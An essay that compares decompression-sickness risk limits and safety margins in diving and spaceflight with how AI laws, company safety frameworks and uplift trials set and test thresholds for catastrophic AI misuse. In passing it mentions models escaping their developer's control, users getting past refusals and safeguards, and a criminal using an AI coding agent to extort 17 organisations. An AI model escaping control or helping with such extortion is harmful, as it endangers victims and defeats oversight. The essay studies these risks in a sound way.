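*Development, Validation and Approval of a Planetary Extravehicular Activity Prebreathe Protocol* (Garbino, Hew-Yang et al., 2024) describes how NASA applied the limits to a 20-minute prebreathe for walking on the Moon or Mars. The testers would accept the protocol if the results showed with 95% confidence that it met the limits. They would reject it after any serious case, or if the results showed with 70% confidence that it exceeded either of the other limits. Any result in between would lead to a review and more data collection. Requiring less confidence to reject than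 to accept makes sense because the delay from wrongly rejecting a protocol is less harmful than the injuries from wrongly accepting one.

Two mild cases of decompression sickness occurred in 50 simulated spacewalks. The rate was 4%, with confidence limits of 1.1% and 13.5%, so the protocol passed. A third case would have raised the upper limit to about 16%. The count excluded one case in a three-day rehearsal and two cases in ultrasound technicians who were not study subjects, one of whom had followed a different prebreathe.

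The strictest requirement was tested least well, because finding no serious cases of decompression sickness in 50 exposures is compatible with a true risk of nearly 6%. NASA has never had a serious case in space, but its spacewalkers since the Shuttle have worked in weightlessness. Walking raises the risk, so that record may understate it for astronauts on foot.

The limits also apply to one person on one spacewalk. As Garbino and colleagues note, NASA's standard sets no limit on cumulative risk, although planners expect up to 24 hours of spacewalks per person per week. If each spacewalk carries a 4% risk of DCS and the outcomes are independent, an astronaut who makes ten spacewalks has about a one-in-three chance of getting DCS at least once.

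### Bone death, which the trials did not count

All these tolerances concern an illness that usually appears within a day or two. Pressure can also kill bone, probably because bubbles block small blood vessels or damage the fatty marrow. A dead patch in the shaft of the bone usually causes no symptoms, but one just under the surface of a hip or shoulder joint may eventually cause the joint to collapse. *Dysbaric Osteonecrosis in Divers* (Houssaini and Abdelrazik, 2026) dates the first reports of the condition to 1911 in compressed-air workers, three years after Haldane's paper, and to 1936 in divers.

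Dysbaric osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue after work under pressure, typically appears months or years after exposure. *Occupational health surveillance of compressed air workers* (Van Rees Vellinga, Hulshof and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1989 study that found it in 18% of 2,534 tunnel workers and 4% of 4,980 commercial divers. In a group of 123 formerly exposed workers, 56 had bone lesions in 1965 and 96 had them in 1972. Tunnel projects of the 1970s and 1980s mostly recorded decompression sickness (DCS) after fewer than 1% of exposures. This rate isn't directly comparable with the osteonecrosis figures, which count people rather than exposures, but nobody could have guessed how common osteonecrosis was from the DCS rate.

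A trial that checks for pain and paralysis soon after a dive can't detect bone death, however many dives it includes. Margins against DCS probably give some protection, because the two conditions share a cause. Both became rarer after tunnel workers began to breathe oxygen during decompression. No one knows how much protection a given schedule offers. Houssaini and Abdelrazik found hardly any studies that followed divers forward in time, and the surveys they collected reported rates of bone death from 0–3% in military divers to 77% in a group of 39 Mexican fishermen. The samples were small and the imaging methods differed, so the size of that gap is uncertain. A lesion also doesn't always cause disability. *Psychological and physical correlates of musculoskeletal symptoms in male professional divers* describes clinical problems from bone death as uncommon in a British workforce.

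### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers also have to choose which harm to prevent and how much risk to accept, but most state neither choice directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which cap the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a risk threshold might require that an AI system raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

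Several industries specify which harm to prevent and how much risk of it to accept. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of death to an individual member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

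Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they refer to what people care about, but that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The developer first states how much risk is tolerable. It then maps how an AI capability could lead to the harm, finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and works out which safeguards would bring the risk back within it.

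Suppose, with invented numbers, that we tolerate a rise of one in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. If ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 10,000 without exceeding the tolerance. The capability threshold should be set at the level of ability that would produce that increase. If there are 100 groups instead, the permitted increase falls to one in 100,000 per group, and the threshold must be lower.

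Nobody has reliable figures for either step, which is why Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. Even a rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. A developer that starts from a phrase such as "meaningful help to a novice" can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low, because it hasn't specified what the threshold is supposed to achieve.

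### What laws and companies have written down

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The bill does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material".

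New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition. The original version set the threshold at 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed the amended text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's bill also started at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The threshold is a decision, like the Navy's 2%, and no discovery about AI explains the change from 100 to 50.

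The words "single incident" probably exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of small AI-assisted frauds that together cost more than $1 billion. That exclusion may be sensible in a law about catastrophes, but a developer that tests only for what the law defines could miss slow harm, just as decompression trials missed bone death.

Signatories of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting acceptance criteria for systemic risks and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must fix its risk tiers in advance so that it can't relax them just before a release. The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable.

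Companies have been reluctant to say. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Not one policy combined a severity with a probability, although OpenAI and xAI did put numbers on the harm:

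| Definition | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, original version | 100 or more killed | $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An attack that killed 200 people would thus count as a catastrophe in California but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

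Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, using criteria from a framework that some of the same researchers had helped to write. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy. These points qualify the scores, but the absence of any stated probability doesn't depend on the grading.

### Who bears the risk

A recreational diver chooses to dive, enjoys it and can usually get treatment if something goes wrong. NASA (2003) thanked 731 volunteers in its decompression research for their willingness to accept some health risk. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to any risk, and might never have used the model. This is reason enough not to apply a diving figure such as 2% or 15% to AI.

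Consent is less clear when diving is a job. Navy commanders set the tolerance for divers under orders, and they gave morale and the pace of operations as their reasons for the 2% limit. Records from a tunnel project in Chennai showed three cases of DCS in 35,000 exposures, but a researcher on the project, quoted by Van Rees Vellinga and colleagues, warned that workers "often keep quiet because of fear of reprisal by the employer". Still, the people who might get hurt in diving are at least taking part. When an AI developer sets its own tolerance, it gets the revenue from a release while outsiders bear most of the danger. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds, and mention public consultation as one way to involve the people affected.

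Consent is only one reason organisations accept risk. Some require that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable, and US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The British nuclear limits are a closer precedent for AI than any rate of decompression sickness, because they protect people who never agreed to the risk.

Diving's practice of accepting more risk when recovery is more likely does carry over to AI. The Navy's planners allowed a 10% risk beside a recompression chamber and 2.3% where the nearest one might be far away. The tolerance for an engineered pandemic, which nobody could reverse, should likewise be far lower than for a cyberattack whose damage is mostly financial. Separate limits for separate harms, like the Navy's for mild and serious DCS, would allow for this, but the California and New York definitions put 51 deaths and a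 billion dollars of damage in the same category.

### The case for a number, and the case against

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that has committed to a numerical risk limit will find it harder to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A numerical limit also lets a company compare spending on different dangers, and leaves it free to find better safeguards as long as the risk stays below the limit. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can see when a company relaxes an explicit risk tolerance, whereas an implicit one can weaken unnoticed.

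Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating AI risk is extremely hard, and that a numerical limit gives people an incentive to produce low estimates. Diving gives some idea of how wrong estimates can be. The Navy's probabilistic model estimated a 7.4% risk of DCS from surfacing directly after a very long stay at 6 metres. Divers had made 62 such ascents without a case of DCS, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the model were right. Thalmann judged that the model overestimated the risk about threefold in this range. It had been fitted to thousands of dives with known outcomes, but there are no comparable data for estimating the chance of an AI-enabled attack.

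One way to avoid setting a numerical risk limit is to require only that a new procedure be no riskier than the old one. Thalmann did this for most of his comparisons, which was reasonable because the Navy had decades of injury records for the old procedure. When Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, both had similar clauses that let the company judge its safeguards against the risk competitors were already creating. But AI companies have no such records for each other's models, and if each measures itself against the rest, all of them can lower their safety standards together.

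False precision is a strong objection to risk estimates but a weaker one to risk tolerances, because a tolerance states how much risk is acceptable, not how much exists, and so can't be inaccurate. A developer could set a limit of a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people, even if it can't yet show that its model complies. Evaluators would then know which harm to study and roughly how rare it has to be, and the public could object that the limit is too high. The developer would still have an incentive to produce low estimates, which is a good reason to have someone else make them.

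## Testing whether evaluation results predict harm

A developer that sets itself a risk limit still has to estimate its model's risk, mostly from test scores. To do that, it must know how often people attempt attacks, how much the model improves their chances of success, and how much damage a successful attack does. Researchers have at least some data on all three for cyberattacks, but for biological attacks they have tested only a few parts of the model's effect on an attacker's chances.

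### Attempts, chance of success and damage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* writes the harm model as a product. For each pathway, meaning a way in which one kind of attacker might do one kind of damage, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the value of this product with AI minus its value without AI, summed over all pathways.

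As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $1 million per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $16 million to $36 million. A capability test gives information about the success rate but very little about the number of attempts, although AI can increase harm simply by leading more people to try.

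A navy that validates a dive table only has to estimate P. It knows how many dives its divers make, and its doctors can examine anyone who gets hurt. In AI all three terms are uncertain, and for biology they are much more so:

| Term | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Surveys of victims, crime reports | Almost no modern cases |
| Chance of success | Breach records, simulated networks | Laboratory stand-ins, graded written plans |
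| Harm per success | Cost estimates | Hypothetical casualty counts |

For cyber risk, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its evidence on P comes from a cyber range, a simulated company network in which an AI model must complete a 32-step attack. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. Two models released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations. The paper's provisional floor is that stronger safeguards are due once a model completes the whole attack at all within a fixed computing budget.

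The researchers also calculate that public access to a model as able as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This figure is much less reliable than the floor. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and they chose the figures for individual pathways to make the total $500 billion. They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI, although 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. They make a strong claim only about public access, which by their estimates would add more than $1 billion of harm a year even at the bottom of the baseline range.

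The floor is based on the observed change from no completed attacks to some, so it would stay the same even if all the dollar figures changed. This makes it easier to defend, but it also means that nobody has tied the trigger to an amount of harm. A completed attack on a simulated network is still a test result, which the paper treats only as a proxy for success against real companies.

The paper offers no floor for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can count attempts or has observed how often a full attack succeeds. Cyber analysts can correct a bad estimate when breach reports come in. Biosecurity experts can refine their estimates by questioning one another, but they have no record of attacks to check them against. No single biology test covers every stage, has been validated by outsiders and still leaves models room to improve. The simulated network roughly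 meets all three conditions.

### Five uncertain stages

An attack usually has several stages and fails if any necessary stage fails. Its chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five stages has an overall chance of 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Suppose each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. If all are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2^5, or 32. The true chance of success could then be anything from 0.1% to 100%, so the estimate is practically uninformative.

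This worst case overstates the error if the five mistakes are independent, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors in a product grow with the square root of the number of stages, so the combined uncertainty is about 2^√5, or a factor of 4.7. The chance of success would then be between about 0.7% and 15%. The possible underestimate is also limited, because no probability can exceed 100%. If the estimate is 80% at each stage, the product is about 33%, so the true probability can be at most about three times as high.

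The errors at different stages of an AI harm model are probably not independent. The same experts tend to estimate every stage, and if they overrate the importance of hands-on skill, they will underrate a novice's chances at each one. The total error would then be closer to a factor of 32 than to a factor of 4.7.

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage of an attack also gives the wrong result when attackers differ in skill, even if every average is right. Suppose 20% of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is 26%, and multiplying the averages gives 6.8%. But the skilled attackers who pass the first stage mostly pass the second too, so the real success rate is 17%. The biological model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids this error by estimating each stage separately for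 each type of attacker, but its cyber model doesn't account for the correlation between stages.

Leaving out alternative routes has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of entering a company's network through a phishing email and a 20% chance of entering through a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. A model that included only one route would understate the company's risk.

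In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to handle these dependencies. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities feeding into it. A single quantity for the attacker's skill can feed into every stage, which removes the error in the example above. In their phishing case study, factors include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how many they can send, and how defenders use AI themselves.

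The network also shows how far new evidence should change the estimate. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model makes phishing much more effective. If it does, a field trial has a 60% chance of showing a large rise in clicks, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. If the trial shows such a rise, our estimate goes from 30% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. If the network's probabilities are guesses, its results are guesses too, and Jackson and colleagues find existing cyber thresholds only weakly connected to evidence. Phishing is a sensible place to begin because it happens all the time, so people would notice if the network's predictions were wrong.

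### Better than experts on paper

A written test is the easiest way to get evidence about P. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have approached the maximum score on most other public multiple-choice tests of this kind, so those tests no longer distinguish between models.

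Written tests were more useful while models did badly on them. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, so a low score was good evidence of safety, provided that the testers had brought out the model's full ability. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because it shows that the model can answer the questions, while the harm depends on whether a person can get those answers out of it, recognise the wrong ones, and carry out the work.

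Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. On one long virology task, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81, but its generally more capable successor, Mythos 5, scored 0.77. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points under the marking scheme, and did not believe the model had become less able.

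### An eight-week trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which tested whether AI helps people do the work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology requests.

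Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. The three core tasks represented the laboratory part of producing a virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This suggests that AI made no difference or slightly reduced success, but the interval is wide enough to include an increase from 6.6% to about 17%.

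The trial fairly well excludes a tripling of the success rate, at least for these people, tasks and models, but it does not exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take at least 250 people per group. The same problem arises when DCS is rare, because a trial without injuries gives little evidence about the risk unless it includes hundreds of dives.

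Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference was larger and significant, but this is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one task out of several and a subset of participants. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps but did not finish the core tasks more often.

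This last pattern, which also appears in the cyber results, is a reason to be cautious about using partial progress to measure danger. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but one completed the whole attack in two of ten runs and the other in six of ten. With so few runs, the difference may be luck, but the average number of steps does not determine how often a model completes the attack.

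The novices had trouble getting good help. Models often gave wrong technical advice on one of the harder tasks, and beginners can't easily spot such mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though pictures of an experiment can help a model find what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More experienced users might do better, so the trial may understate the risk from a determined attacker. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

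### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Howle and his colleagues could fit their decompression model to dives made as early as 1944, because the human body has not changed since. Results from AI trials become outdated much faster. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher who worked on that randomised controlled trial, reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The AI group received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the results mix older and newer models. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the far more capable Mythos Preview followed in April.

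A null result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is still useful as a baseline, because people's success rate without AI should change slowly. If a later trial found that 20% of novices succeeded with AI, that result would be much easier to interpret now that we know roughly 7% succeed without it.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to validate the cheap tests that developers run on every model in between. This is a good idea, but it will take several trials to learn how laboratory success changes as test scores rise. It also depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once it has published the model for anyone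 to download.

### Trials of written plans

Most uplift trials by developers stop at a written plan, which takes less time than laboratory work. Few companies had reported even this kind of trial by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

That trial appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside experts graded the plans. The group with only the internet scored 25% ± 13%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which is 2.53 times as high. Every plan contained at least one error that would have made it fail.

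Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but its uncertainty range extends above it. The range is about 1.7 to 3.6 if the ± figures are the spread of individual scores, and wider if they are margins of error on the averages. The ratio could not have reached the upper threshold of five, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of four. Anthropic did allow a raw figure of 0.8 as an alternative trigger.

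Opus 4 more than doubled plan scores in the written trial. In the laboratory trial, it was one of several models available to novices that together produced no measurable rise in completed work. Because the participants and tasks differed, the gap between these results doesn't cleanly measure how much of the uplift on paper is lost in the laboratory. But the gap is the reason to doubt any conversion from planning scores to risk. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, and wrote that it was not sure how measured uplift translates into the real world.

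For Mythos Preview, the company set a harder task, giving biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6, and every procedure contained at least one.

A drop from 6.6 fatal errors to 4.3 is hard to translate into the harm model. In both groups, the estimated chance of success was zero if people followed the procedures as written. That chance could stay at zero for several more generations of models and then rise quickly, or users with some expertise might already be able to correct the remaining errors. The groups were also small, which makes the error counts noisy. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 made only 5.6 such errors, fewer than the group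 using its successor, but it could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three.

A later exercise with Mythos 5 gave a more worrying result. Six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model can make up for missing expertise. That interpretation may be right, but if the model had made the teams exactly equal, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five by chance. No teams worked without AI, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

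Anthropic concedes that it could not test in practice whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 evaluations would work. It also gives less weight to high scores because AI often does worse in real use than on well-defined tests. This is reasonable, although the company bases it mainly on experience with software. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on chemical and biological risk for the next version, urges the company to run larger human trials and commission independent assessments.

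### What to test when nobody can test the catastrophe

The US Navy could test a new set of schedules on its divers 120 times and count the injuries. This was acceptable because the worst likely outcome was treatable, the volunteers had agreed to the risk and a recompression chamber was at hand. Researchers can't measure how AI changes the death toll of biological attacks in the same way, because they would have to let people attempt attacks with and without it. More money or better methods won't change this, so the last step of the biological harm model will remain untested unless an attack happens.

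The earlier steps can be tested, most directly by having people do harmless work that requires the same skills, as Hong and colleagues did with novices. A similar trial with trained biologists would be harder to run because, as METR notes, experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. But it would matter more for the higher capability thresholds, which concern help to people who already have expertise.

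Researchers can also test the accuracy of the expert estimates used where data are missing. Biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasts were made before the results were known, so comparing the two is validation in the strict sense. The first prediction is compatible with the data, given how few people took part, but the second is far too high. The experts erred on the side of caution here, though one trial can't show whether they usually do.

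In cybersecurity, tests can come much closer to real conditions. AI systems search widely used software for unknown flaws, and its maintainers can confirm whether each flaw is real. One such project had found 203 by the time *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* appeared. Evaluators can also test safeguards, for instance by measuring how often people get past a model's refusals or a company's identity checks. Jackson and colleagues describe a real attack in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. There was no control group, so nobody can say how far the same person would have got without AI, but the case shows that this pathway to harm exists.

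Data on small attacks is not enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. When Howle and his colleagues estimated the risk of serious DCS, they had at least 20 serious cases among their 190, all from the same collection of dives as the mild ones. Cybercrime provides plenty of mild cases, but nobody knows how many to expect for each attack that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, or whether AI raises both at the same rate. For AI-assisted biological attacks, there is no record of mild cases to extrapolate from.

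## Choosing the form and size of the margin

A developer that can't check how test scores relate to harm still has to decide how far below the supposed danger level to act. It needs a unit for that margin before it can choose the size. In the 1990s, the decompression researcher Erik Baker gave divers such a unit by devising gradient factors, which lower a dive computer's limit by a percentage the diver chooses.

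### Shrinking the limit by a percentage

Before that, according to DAN's *Gradient Factors*, divers improvised a margin by stopping well short of the table's limit, or by looking up a greater depth or a longer time than the real one. Similarly, a diver breathing nitrox, which has more oxygen and less nitrogen than air, could leave the dive computer set to air. The computer would then overestimate the nitrogen in the body and call for an earlier ascent, but it would also underestimate the oxygen, which is toxic at high pressure, and might fail to warn of too much. DAN recommends giving the computer true inputs and lowering the limit instead. An AI developer can likewise add margin by lowering its capability threshold or by inflating its test scores, but inflating the scores spoils them for other uses, such as comparing one model with the next.

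A gradient factor works on the excess gas in a compartment. The M-value caps the gas pressure there, so the allowed excess is the M-value minus the surrounding pressure. The factor, GF, takes a fraction of that excess:

P_allowed = P_amb + GF × (M − P_amb)

At 100% the diver may use the whole M-value, and at 0% the compartment may hold no excess at all.

Take again the 8-minute compartment of a diver who breathes air at 30 metres. Its M-value at the surface is 2.535 bar, which is 1.535 bar above the surrounding pressure. A factor of 85% allows 1 + 0.85 × 1.535, or 2.30 bar. The compartment holds 3.11 − 2.37 × 2^(−t/8) bar after t minutes, so it reaches the new limit after about 12.5 minutes instead of 16. The table gives the same calculation for other settings and for 40 metres, again for this compartment alone:

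| Factor at the surface | Pressure allowed | Time at 30 m | Time at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.54 bar | 16.3 min | 9.7 min |
| 85% | 2.30 bar | 12.5 min | 7.9 min |
| 70% | 2.07 bar | 9.6 min | 6.3 min |

DAN's shorthand for the factor, a percentage of the M-value, is slightly imprecise. If it were literally correct, a factor of 85% would set the limit at 2.15 bar, and the diver would have only 10.5 minutes.

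Most computers that use gradient factors take two, written as a pair such as 30/85. The low factor determines the depth of the first stop, and the high factor caps the excess at the surface. Between the two, the computer raises the factor linearly. If the diver stays at 30 metres for 25 minutes, the compartment holds 2.84 bar, and the full M-value would put the first stop at 3 metres. With a low factor of 30, the compartment's limit is 2.85 bar at 12 metres but only 2.50 bar at 9 metres, so the diver must first stop at 12. The factor then rises to about 44 at 9 metres, 58 at 6 metres, 71 at 3 metres and 85 at the surface.

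DAN prefers the setting 30/70 to 15/85, partly because a very deep first stop lets slower tissues keep absorbing gas, and partly because a high factor of 70 leaves the diver with less excess gas at the surface. On ordinary recreational dives the high factor usually matters more, because divers who ascend slowly often never reach the limit set by the low one.

### A percentage with no risk attached

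Neither factor measures risk. A high factor of 85 means that the diver surfaces with at most 85% of the excess that the model permits, not that the dive is 15% safer. The same setting cuts the time by 24% at 30 metres and by 19% at 40 metres, but neither figure measures how far the chance of DCS has fallen. DAN calls 85 "a modest buffer from a theoretical limit" and warns that it may be too little for susceptible divers, but does not quantify the risk.

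The factor also carries over any error in the limit it scales. If the true surfacing limit of the 8-minute compartment were 10% lower than Bühlmann's, it would be 2.28 bar, and a computer set to 85 would still let the diver reach 2.30 bar. That setting lowers Bühlmann's limit by only 9%, because the 15% reduction applies to the excess over the surrounding pressure, and that excess is about 60% of the limit here.

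Gradient factors can also measure how hard a past dive was. In *Gradient Factor Calculations*, Menduno describes how researchers on DAN's study of DCS risk factors took each recorded dive and calculated the highest percentage that any of the 16 compartments had reached. This puts very different dives on one scale, so in principle researchers could count the dives with and without injuries at each level and find out how much safer 70 is than 85. They would need a great many dives, because DCS is rare.

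The alternative is to set the margin by a target probability, as the US Navy did when it planned its helium schedules for an estimated 4% risk of DCS. In a probabilistic model, a 4% target allows an accumulated hazard of 0.041, and the 2.3% that Navy supervisors once agreed for shorter decompressions allows 0.023. To lower the target from 4% to 2.3%, a planner lengthens the stops until the calculated hazard falls by 43%. The planner can state the expected benefit, which should be 17 fewer cases per 1,000 dives taken to the limit. The planner can also keep the same target across depths and times, whereas a fixed gradient factor lets the risk vary between schedules.

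A probability target seems the better form of margin wherever people have the data to support it, but the stated risk can be wrong. Thalmann found that the Navy's model overestimated the risk about threefold for one kind of dive. If it underestimated the risk by as much for another kind, a 2.3% target would mean a risk of about 7%. The Navy could at least look for such errors in its dive records. AI developers lack such records, and have mostly set margins that resemble gradient factors, as a distance below a level they chose themselves.

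### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires signatories to include a safety margin whenever they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must suit the risk and allow for three uncertainties.

A safety margin can allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The first is change in the source of the risk, for instance if a model becomes more capable after its assessment because someone gives it better tools. The second is error in the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. The past accuracy of similar assessments can help in estimating this error. The third is that safeguards may work less well than expected because users get round them, disable them or turn them against their purpose.

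The code sets no minimum size for margins, but Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office as part of their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. Other measures require much of the information needed to calculate a margin. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They must also justify the points at which they run lighter tests. They may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access.

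A company could comply with a paragraph that contains no arithmetic, but the duty to report should still make it harder to claim a margin without saying what it covers. The reference to past accuracy is the most useful part, because validation means checking how assessments like this one have turned out.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) tried to quantify its margin in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new technique halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, a model trained with it counts as having used twice the computation it actually used.

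Anthropic worried that a model could pass a dangerous level between tests, because companies train models in large steps and serious testing takes time. It therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to have its tests trigger at a level sixfold below the capabilities that worried it.

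Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. A model that scores just under the trigger on one test may have almost four times the triggering level of compute by the next, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the dangerous level. Anthropic meant this remainder to let training continue safely during evaluations.

If a test did trigger and the next level of security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. There were then three possibilities:

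- If the model turned out to be well short of danger, so that the real buffer was more than sixfold, the company would write new tests and update its policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close to danger, training would stay paused until the stronger security was in place.
- If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to it at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete it.

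Anthropic also planned what to do if it found that it had underestimated a model already on sale. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

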